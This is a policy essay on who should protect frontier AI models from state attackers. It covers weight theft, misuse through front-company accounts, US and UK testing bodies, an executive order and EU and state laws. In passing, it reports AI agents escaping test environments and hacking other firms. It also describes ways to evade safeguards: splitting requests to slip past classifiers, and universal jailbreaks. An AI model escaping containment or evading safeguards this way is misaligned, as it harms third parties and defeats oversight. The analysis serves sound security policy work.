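Experience in other industries favours compulsion. Mitch and colleagues found that the bodies behind the seven security regimes they studied enforced common standards on companies because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For AI, the paper compares four approaches and rates government-enforced standards highest for security, including against states, and self-regulation with voluntary government help lowest. The highest-rated approach would also place a heavy burden on industry. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about designs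 that nobody has tried for AI. Government operation is not among the four, so the comparison can't show that compulsion would be more secure than that.

Collective action strengthens the case for a rule that covers every developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies have equally capable models, each faces a separate 20% chance of theft, and society loses $100 billion if a state gets either model. With no defences, the chance of losing at least one model is 36%. If one company buys the defence, the chance falls to 24%, and if both do, it falls to just under 10%. The first purchase is worth $12 billion a year to society and the second about $14 billion. The difference is larger if attackers can choose their target, because they will go after the weaker company and the first purchase will achieve very little until the second company buys the defence too.

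### Weight theft and account misuse

All four factual premises apply to weight theft to some extent. But the developer still holds the weights and controls the systems around them, so governments and developers should both work on preventing theft.

The argument works much less well for account misuse, because the capability premise is partly backwards. As the front company example showed, the developer can see the requests and close the account, but a government sees no requests unless somebody passes them on or the law gives it access.

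Public evidence of this kind of misuse comes largely from developers. Bengio and colleagues, citing security analyses by AI companies, report that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Developers can evidently catch some of these users, but the number they miss is unknown, because outsiders see only the cases that a company has found and chosen to publish.

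A government that wanted to take over the job would need continuous access to what customers ask. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Almost none of them are foreign agents. Letting a security agency read their conversations would be far more intrusive than posting guards at a data centre. It would also give the agency business secrets and private confessions that have nothing to do with national defence.

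The argument that developers lack an incentive to act is stronger for misuse than for theft. A thief takes something valuable from the developer, but a front company is a paying customer. Unless someone traces an attack back to the model, the developer may lose nothing from the misuse and may lose revenue by stopping it. A government takeover of the job would solve the incentive problem, but the government can't see the accounts. Since only the developer can watch the traffic, the remedy has to be a rule, a payment or liability that gives the developer a reason to stop misuse.

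The authority premise also adds little, because a company needs no state power to refuse a customer. It may need a government to identify the customer, which requires a legal route for sharing intelligence. Collective action matters more, because a unit that loses its account with one developer can open another with a competitor. A government could require developers to warn each other, or run the channel for those warnings.

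Anthropic may well be right that one company would find it difficult or impossible to make a model highly robust against misuse by states, but it doesn't follow that a government could prevent that misuse. A patient unit could split its work into requests that look harmless, spread them over many accounts and use shell companies that no intelligence agency has heard of. Under the fifth premise, nobody would have a duty to stop such a unit, because nobody would have the means.

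### Should the developer build the model at all?

The argument is only about who should guard a model that already exists, but the developer chose to create that model. If the developer cannot protect a model from states, perhaps it has a duty not to build the model, or at least not to release it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, take a strong version of this view. They argue that humanity should not build AI systems that could cause extinction without justified confidence in a good outcome. They mainly fear that people will lose control of such systems, but they also count misuse by malicious actors among the major dangers. The same reasoning applies to a model that a hostile state could steal and use to cause a catastrophe.

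Belfield would give the decision to a regulator. Before a very large training run, a developer might have to submit a structured case, including details of its security, that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do. If the regulator could not be sure that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead. Being unable to protect the weights would count against the application.

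Developers can reply that if a careful company stops, careless ones will carry on and the world may be no safer. This reply is strong when several rivals are close behind. It is much weaker when one developer is well ahead, because that developer has then created a model that a state couldn't steal from anyone else. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes something like this by committing to delay its most dangerous models when no competitor is close.

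If a developer keeps a finished model in-house, a state has no customer account to misuse, but it can still steal the model. The weights exist and employees use them, so a spy on the staff can get at them. The risk of theft therefore depends mainly on the decision to train the model.

A better reply is that governments often help drive AI development. According to IFP, the value of AI-related US federal contracts rose by almost 1,200% between August 2022 and August 2023, to $4.6 billion. A government that buys advanced models for its own use, or urges companies to build them faster than a rival country, has helped to create the danger and so shares the duty to prevent misuse. The developer must still explain why the model should exist before it is securely protected.

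### Which government?

The conclusion refers to "governments", but a duty has to belong to a particular government. In the running example, an American company develops the model, a foreign unit steals it, and power grids fail in other countries. The American government has legal power over the developer. The victims' governments have a stronger reason to want the weights protected, but they can't order an American company to vet its staff or isolate its servers.

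The incentive premise also applies to governments. In the invented example above, suppose that $70 billion of the $100 billion loss would fall outside the developer's home country. A home government that counts only its own people's losses would value the defence at 0.15 × $30 billion = $4.5 billion a year. It would still pay $2 billion for the defence, but it would not pay $6 billion, even though the defence would save the world as a whole $15 billion. Moving the duty from a company to its government therefore narrows the gap between private and public interest but doesn't close it.

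American proposals reflect this limit. The deterrence strategy that Gekker and colleagues recommend would protect US AI systems, infrastructure and intellectual property from theft, sabotage and coercion. If it worked, people in other countries would benefit, because hostile actors would have fewer stolen models. But those people would have no claim on the United States if it decided a particular theft wasn't worth a confrontation. The strategy also isn't aimed at a state that pays for an ordinary account and uses the model against a third country, since nobody has stolen or sabotaged an American asset.

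One reply is that governments can make agreements. Gekker and colleagues mention intelligence-sharing between allies and treaties that set security requirements, and Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules. Such arrangements could give foreign victims something to rely on. But Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Until they exist, the home government is the best candidate for most tasks because only it has jurisdiction over the developer, but its obligations are mainly to its own citizens.

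### When the developer's own government is the threat

A developer's own government might want to misuse an AI model, for example to identify dissidents or break into journalists' phones. The more of the defence against misuse a developer hands to its government, the harder it becomes for the developer to refuse such a request.

Barnett and Scher compare several ways AI development could go, including one in which the US government runs a national project to develop advanced AI before anyone else. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low in this case, because the project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of the technology. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting harmful rule as high, and they list authoritarian power grabs among the ways the project could fail. For private development under light regulation, they rate the risk of misuse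 as high and the risk of lasting harmful rule as medium. These ratings are their own estimates, but there is a real trade-off between making a model harder to steal by keeping it in one well-guarded place and having enough people who can refuse those who control it.

The objection is strongest against government-run data centres and weakest against simple help. For example, a security service can warn a developer about a job applicant without having access to the model. Government penetration testing falls in between, because an agency that finds a way into a developer's network also learns how to steal from it. Gekker and colleagues say that such programmes must protect the developer's infrastructure as well as the government's secret tools. They also suggest independent audits, possibly through a joint board, so that neither side dominates. Belfield argues that a project shared by the United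 States and its allies would be less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or by big technology companies.

Leaving everything to the developer is not obviously safer, because a chief executive can misuse a model too, and voters can't remove him or her. But the developer's own government has the greatest means and authority to stop misuse, and when that government is the attacker, only the developer, the courts, the legislature or other countries can stop it.

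## Have safety institutes and national laboratories taken on misuse of deployed models by states?

No safety institute or national laboratory has taken on the job of stopping states from misusing deployed models. These bodies test models, and some share knowledge that only governments have, which helps developers decide what to release and what to block. But developers take part voluntarily, and they are still the ones who see what customers ask and can close accounts. In the example of the power-grid unit, a government tester could warn the developer that its model is good at finding flaws in control software, but the warning alone would not end the front company's subscription.

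### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it its present mission. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw this as a continuation of the institute's core work. The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

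According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's mission is to be the industry's main contact in government, help write voluntary standards, and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. Foreign adversaries appear several times on the page, but only as makers of AI. The centre is to assess their models, look for hidden backdoors in them and track how widely people adopt them, but nobody has asked it to find out whether a foreign government is using an American model.

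CAISI can't compel developers, so its access to their models depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that some of the models it evaluated were unreleased, that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, and that the new agreements allow tests in classified settings.

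A test on a model with weak safeguards measures how much the model could help somebody who had got past them. That person could be a criminal or an intelligence officer, so the result is useful for judging state misuse too. But the test can't show whether the developer would notice a foreign unit that patiently spread innocent-looking requests over fifty accounts. To find that out, a tester would have to imitate such a unit for months against the developer's live monitoring, without warning the staff who watch the accounts.

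CAISI also leads an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. The group brings together experts on weapons, hacking and disease to design tests jointly. This gives CAISI expertise it could not afford to hire. However, the group's job is research and testing, and it does not investigate users.

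CAISI is severely limited by its budget. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. RAND's upper limit for the budget of a single OC4 operation, the ordinary kind of state attack, is also $10 million. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Gold that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power for rigorous testing than the big technology companies. She thought the new agreements might help by bringing in more resources.

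CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. AP reports that its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre on an acting basis. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics or the industry's wishes bias the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

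In June 2026 the administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He pointed out that its public findings help other researchers and had exposed security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The pause was not total, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report.

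There is a case for secrecy, because a detailed public report on which American model is best at breaking into control systems would help a state unit that attacks power grids. But if CAISI publishes nothing about American models, outsiders can't tell whether it found a danger or whether the developer did anything about it.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order behind the pause, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to approved organisations. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the testing of such models, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted.

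The NSA and other agencies must develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can do three things:

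- ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the NSA two days would still be taking part. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to a comment by the researcher Michelle Nie in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Center for a New American Security's annotated copy of the order. Some industry officials had called that too long. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The NSA can tell a developer that it finds a model alarming, but it can't use this order to stop the release.

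The choice of trusted partners is the part of the order most relevant to account misuse. While only approved organisations can use a model, a front company has to be approved first, and an agency that knows who owns the company can object. This combines the government's knowledge with the developer's control, but only during early access. Once the developer sells the model to the public, the front company can sign up like anyone else, and the order provides for no further checks.

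Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm reported flaws and distribute patches, most urgent first. If it gets the power grid's software patched before the unit finds the flaw, the unit's AI model will be of little use against that target. The government has therefore taken on part of the job of protecting likely victims. Patching doesn't depend on catching the unit, and it works equally well if the unit uses an open-weight model or one it built itself. Patches may also reach grids abroad that run the same software.

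The order gives the clearinghouse no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget. CISA, which is supposed to help, has lost about a third of its staff since 2025, according to CNAS, and the president has proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS doubts that rural hospitals and local utilities could keep up with the necessary patching even if they had the best models.

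A separate section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In principle this includes a foreign officer, but the section is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors". Prosecution also comes after the damage, and an American court poses little threat to a unit that never leaves its own country.

None of these clauses makes the government responsible for stopping states from misusing AI models. The closest is in the statement of purpose, where Trump makes it US policy to protect American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Model weights would fit that description, but the order never mentions them and assigns no agency to guard them. A presidential memorandum issued three days later does direct security agencies to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI. Under the order, the agencies must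 protect the models that developers lend them for testing, but only as a condition of the developers' cooperation. Under the last section, nobody can enforce any part of the order against the government in court.

The government has accepted a duty to assess how well models can hack and to help fix the software flaws that models find. It has given agencies the authority to do both, but no new funds. It hasn't accepted a duty to find or stop a state that misuses an American model.

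Several of the CNAS researchers think the order is too weak to achieve its purpose. Chilukuri argues that it leaves national security to the judgement and goodwill of a few companies. James Sanders notes that it covers only cyber risks, so a model that helped a state develop a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order also applies only to models that a company plans to release, not those it keeps for its own staff. Caleb Withers, by contrast, suggests that compliance may not be fully voluntary, because developers know that the government can reward or punish them in other ways. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models.

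### How the testing programme has run

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and described it to companies at a White House meeting on August 4. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies will get the details, and CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the text was still not public. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way. If it does, the order mainly changed who is in charge of those tests.

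At the August meeting, officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A voluntary American programme could hardly have forced Chinese developers to submit their models. But American companies such as OpenAI also publish weights, and the only chance to stop misuse of those models is before publication. The government has chosen not to use the programme at that point. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible approach, saying that formal regulation would hold back the industry and be out of date within 48 hours.

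The NSA wants more access than the framework offers. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version on government systems, or getting access for testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had provided an unreleased model, so it is unclear whether the programme is fully working.

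The NSA, which is in charge of judging which models are dangerous in a state's hands, also uses such models itself. Current and former officials told the New York Times, according to Defense One, that the agency was trying out Mythos both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA is well qualified to judge these models because it knows what a skilled intelligence service could do with them. But it also has a reason to want powerful models and to keep quiet about some of the flaws they find, whereas the clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed. Daniel Remler of CNAS questions why the NSA is at the centre of these decisions instead of CAISI, partly because allies may hesitate to adopt technology that an American intelligence agency has vetted.

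The administration has used stronger powers once, outside the voluntary framework. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic on national security grounds, which forced the company to withdraw its most advanced models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Defense One, 2026). Parts of the NSA lost access, and the administration later lifted the restrictions. So the US government can make a developer withdraw a deployed model. But the controls cut off legitimate customers along with any hostile ones, which makes them too disruptive to use each time a front company opens an account.

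In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices followed several cases that summer in which developers' own agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover harmful actions nobody instructed the agent to take. If an adversary tells an agent to attack a power grid, or tricks it into doing so, the agencies don't count the attack as such an incident. These three agencies are the best placed to write joint guidance on state misuse, but their joint guidance so far doesn't address it.

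### The nuclear classifier and other laboratory work

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear arsenal and oversees the laboratories that design the weapons. It knows which questions a weapons designer would ask, which an AI developer can't lawfully find out by itself because much of the information is classified. In a blog post on how the government could help AI companies, CSET cites the NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks as an example of a working partnership.

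That partnership has also produced a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had developed a classifier with the NNSA and Energy Department laboratories to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic built the classifier from a list of warning signs that the NNSA supplied, and tested it on synthetic conversations. The company reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and said it was already running the classifier on conversations with Claude.

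The NNSA could pass on warning signs without revealing how to build a bomb, and Anthropic could apply them without giving the government its customers' conversations. The NNSA has helped Anthropic detect misuse but has not taken over the job. Anthropic operates the classifier and has to decide what to do when a conversation looks suspicious.

The classifier does little to hinder a state that already has nuclear weapons, because such a state employs people who know more than Claude does and has little reason to ask it. A state that wants nuclear weapons might ask, but its physicists could split a design problem into questions about metallurgy, explosives and electronics that each look harmless. The 96% figure is weak evidence that the classifier would catch them, since it comes from conversations made up for the test and not from professionals trying to avoid detection. It is also Anthropic's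 own figure. A state that gets caught can try another developer's model, unless that developer has a similar classifier.

The same method would be harder to apply to hacking. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to shape the core of a nuclear weapon, so the subject is a useful warning sign, but a request to find software flaws is not. An intelligence agency could still help by sharing information about the habits, tools and internet addresses of particular hacking groups, though this would go out of date sooner than information about the physics of a bomb.

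National laboratories also work with CAISI. Under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments, the laboratories use classified data to test whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. CSET wants this work to continue. How useful the tests are to a developer depends on how much the testers can tell staff without security clearances. The public will probably never see the most important results.

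### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to AI risks that affect security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. It has a larger budget than CAISI, around $80 million a year going by AP's comparison.

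The institute tests models' safeguards as well as their abilities. Its staff act as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found them in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

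This is real progress against amateurs, most of whom lack the skill and would give up long before seven hours. It helps much less against a state. RAND's OC4 attacker has a hundred people for a year, or about 200,000 working hours, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, all of them can use it. The developer can fix the weakness when it notices, so the attackers may have to start again several times, but they have enough people and time to do so. The institute's test therefore supports Anthropic's view that making a model robust against states is extremely hard.

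The institute is a research body, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is responsible for defending Britain against foreign hackers. The centre advises organisations and helps them deal with serious attacks, and the institute draws on its expertise. According to The Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, the NSA's British counterparts got access to Mythos through the institute. The intelligence services can thus learn what developers' models can do through a civilian body that the developers trust with them. Neither the institute's testing nor the centre's advice involves watching a developer's customers for foreign agents.

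### Who does what

Coordination is weakest between developers, who monitor for misuse, and intelligence agencies, which are often needed to identify who is behind it. CSET suggests several ways they could share information, including a programme that CISA already runs with private companies, the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, and a new information-sharing centre for AI. It also warns that agencies will withhold some intelligence to protect their sources. Companies already do some of this work among themselves. Microsoft, for example, helps OpenAI monitor attacks. But neither the executive order nor CAISI's published mission obliges an agency to answer when a developer asks who owns an account.

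| Function | Who performs it | What it does about a state user |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models and safeguards | Developers; CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute by agreement; the NSA under the voluntary framework | Shows what a state could do with the model, without looking for one that is using it |
| Supplying classified knowledge | The NNSA, national laboratories and intelligence agencies, when they choose to | Helps the developer recognise dangerous requests, most clearly about nuclear weapons |
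| Monitoring accounts | Developers, and cloud companies that resell access | Can reveal suspicious behaviour, but seldom who is behind it |
| Attribution | Developers from account data; intelligence agencies from their own sources | Works best when the two share information, which no one has to do |
| Disruption | Developers by closing accounts; prosecutors after a crime; the US government by restricting a whole model | Closing an account stops the user until it opens another; the government's measures come late or affect every customer |

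## Do laws make developers defend against states?

None of the main frontier AI laws, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, expressly requires a developer to withstand an attack by a state, and none gives that duty to a public body. All four leave security to the developer. EU law comes closest to covering attacks by states, because the regulator can challenge a developer's choice of which attackers to guard against. Under the three American laws, developers describe their own security and can apparently leave out state attackers.

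### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Under Measure 6.1, a developer that signs this chapter must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

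The glossary describes a non-state external threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months on one operation, with a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the target. This is almost identical to RAND's OC3, the class just below the ordinary state attacker. Insider threats include industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, so an officer the power-grid unit plants on the staff would probably count, whoever employs him. The unit's hackers can only count as "other expected threat actors".

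There is a good case that laws do make developers defend against states. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a developer can't ignore the residual category. The goal must also take account of what the model can do now and may do later. A developer whose model can find flaws in a power grid's software has good reason to expect threats from foreign intelligence services, especially if its own framework mentions them.

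The developer could reply that the drafters wrote "non-state" on purpose, and gave a team size and budget for criminals but not for governments. Even if states count, the Code sets no minimum strength of attack that a developer must withstand. A goal that covered only untargeted campaigns by state-sponsored groups, as Anthropic's did in 2025, might satisfy the wording. The Code's list of security measures includes encryption, background checks on staff and a register of every device that stores the weights, but not the isolated network that RAND requires at SL5.

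The Code is also voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signing does not prove compliance. But signatories must tell the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, their security goal and how their defences meet it, so the AI Office can object to a goal that omits states. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million.

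The security commitment ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

For account misuse, the Code doesn't distinguish states from other users. Developers must assess whether a model could make cyber attacks much more damaging, and their safeguards must hold up against people who try to get around them. Their testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. If the scenario involves a state unit, developers must test the model as that unit would, but they write the scenarios themselves.

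### What the Commission has asked

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026 and first used them later that month, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing their models. This includes theft by a government's hackers, though she did not single them out. She also wanted to know how developers monitor the use of models after release, which is relevant to states that use models through front companies.

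In October, Virkkunen said the security requests had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She named biological weapons and terrorists with access to advanced models as future dangers, but did not mention theft by foreign governments.

Developers have to answer these requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Commission can therefore find out which attackers each developer includes in its goal, though Virkkunen's remarks don't indicate whether she thinks states must be among them.

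In the best-known enforcement case so far, the AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies (Euronews, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, so the AI Office may find it hard to enforce a strict reading of the security goal, even with large fines.

### California's SB 53

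California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

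The clause is broad enough to include states, because a foreign intelligence service is an external party. But it requires only a description of the security, and the legislature set no standard for how good that security must be. A framework that openly excludes state attackers and describes adequate protection only against criminals would seem to comply.

The developer's own promises do become enforceable. If it breaks them, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that cuts corners on defending against states breaks the law only if it promised to withstand them, which gives developers a reason to promise little. They can also weaken an existing promise, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small compared with the $2 billion a year that the defence cost in the earlier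 invented example.

The public may not be able to tell whether a developer's framework includes states, because developers can redact the published version to protect their cybersecurity or US national security. However, they must describe and justify the redactions where they safely can.

SB 53 also does little about a state that uses a model through a paid account. The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers a cyber attack only if a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If the unit's officers use the model to find a flaw and then direct the attack themselves, the risk falls outside the definition, even if the blackout kills more than 50 people. Expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons does count, with no exception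 for foreign states. The definition does exempt lawful activity of the US federal government.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should have the power to set and enforce security standards for companies. The advocacy group also objects that the California law will be hard to keep up to date. Developers can revise the frameworks they write for themselves as quickly as attackers change their methods, but each developer decides whether its framework gets stronger or weaker.

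### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger law. The original RAISE Act of June 2025 required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A court might eventually have had to decide whether a defence that could not stop a state was reasonable. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California in having developers publish their own frameworks. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can make rules, so New York may still add some detail.

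Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 in 2026. The frameworks it requires must cover cybersecurity protections for model weights from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the bill's core requirements substantially the same as those of California and New York. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

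Illinois adds an annual independent audit, also from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor examines the risks of the developer's models and the developer's measures against those risks. The developer must publish a summary and give Illinois the full report on request. An audit could reveal that a company's security is worse than it claims. A bold auditor might also point out that ignoring threats from states creates a serious risk, but the auditor cannot set a higher standard.

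### A theft from a developer that kept its promises

A Californian developer sells its model in New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code. In its published framework, it promises to stop criminals, but not states that target the company specifically. Its auditor confirms that it keeps every promise. On May 1, 2028, the developer discovers that the power-grid unit has used an unknown software flaw to copy the model's weights.

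The Code requires the developer to report the theft to the AI Office within five days. In California it does not have to report the theft, because SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", and so far nobody has been hurt. The developer may still choose to call the FBI.

New York and Illinois probably have the same gap, because MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three state laws as nearly identical. However, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable in Illinois without mentioning injury. If that is right, a developer in Illinois must report such access within 72 hours even if it injures no one. New York's original Act also treated unauthorised access as a reportable incident in itself, according to Mondaq's *New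 York's RAISE Act*.

The developer has probably not broken any of the state laws. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise, but this case involves none of these. The AI Office could argue that the developer should have expected an attack by a government and included it in its security goal. If that argument succeeds, the office could fine the developer.

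On June 10, the unit uses the stolen model to find a flaw in the software of a European power grid, then destroys several large transformers. Patients die in the blackout. On June 20, an intelligence agency tells the developer that the unit used its model, and the developer concludes the same day that the theft led to the deaths.

| Law | Report due for the theft alone | Report due after the deaths | What the recipient must do |
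|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for signatories | May 6, to the AI Office | June 22 if the disruption is irreversible, otherwise June 25; to the AI Office and any relevant national authorities | No set response; the AI Office may investigate, demand measures or fine the developer |
| California's SB 53 | None | July 5, to the Office of Emergency Services | Review the report and include anonymised information in an annual report; it may inform the federal government |
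| New York's RAISE Act | Probably none | June 23, to the new state office | Run the reporting system; it may enforce parts of the Act against the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably none | June 23, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Include the incident in an aggregated report once reviewed |

If more lives are in imminent danger, California and Illinois give the developer only 24 hours to report to an appropriate authority, which in California can be the police. But this rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and in California a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't qualify. SB 53 therefore did not require the developer to warn anybody during the six weeks when a warning might have helped the grid's operators.

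The later deadlines also depend on what the developer finds out. It has no logs from the stolen copy, so it might never have had to report the deaths if the intelligence agency had kept quiet. The 72 hours start at different times in Illinois and New York. In Illinois, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), they start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. In New York, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they start when the developer has determined that an incident happened, so a slow internal investigation can delay the report.

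Even a prompt incident report may not lead to much government action. California's Office of Emergency Services only has to review the report. It does not have to tell the FBI, an intelligence agency or the operators of other power grids, although the state legislature wrote in SB 53 that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The AI Office has much stronger powers, but they apply to the developer that lost the weights, not to the unit that took them.

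### Have legislators accepted the handoff?

Legislators have not settled whether developers may leave defense against states to governments. None has given a public body the task of stopping states, and none has required developers to withstand them. The EU's Code came close to requiring this of developers with the words "other expected threat actors", and New York came close with its original requirement of reasonable protection.

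They may have had good reasons. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the Commission could hardly have taken on the duty itself. American states have no foreign intelligence services and do not conduct foreign policy. Developers cannot yet meet SL5, so a law that required them to stop every state attack might in effect have banned the most capable models.

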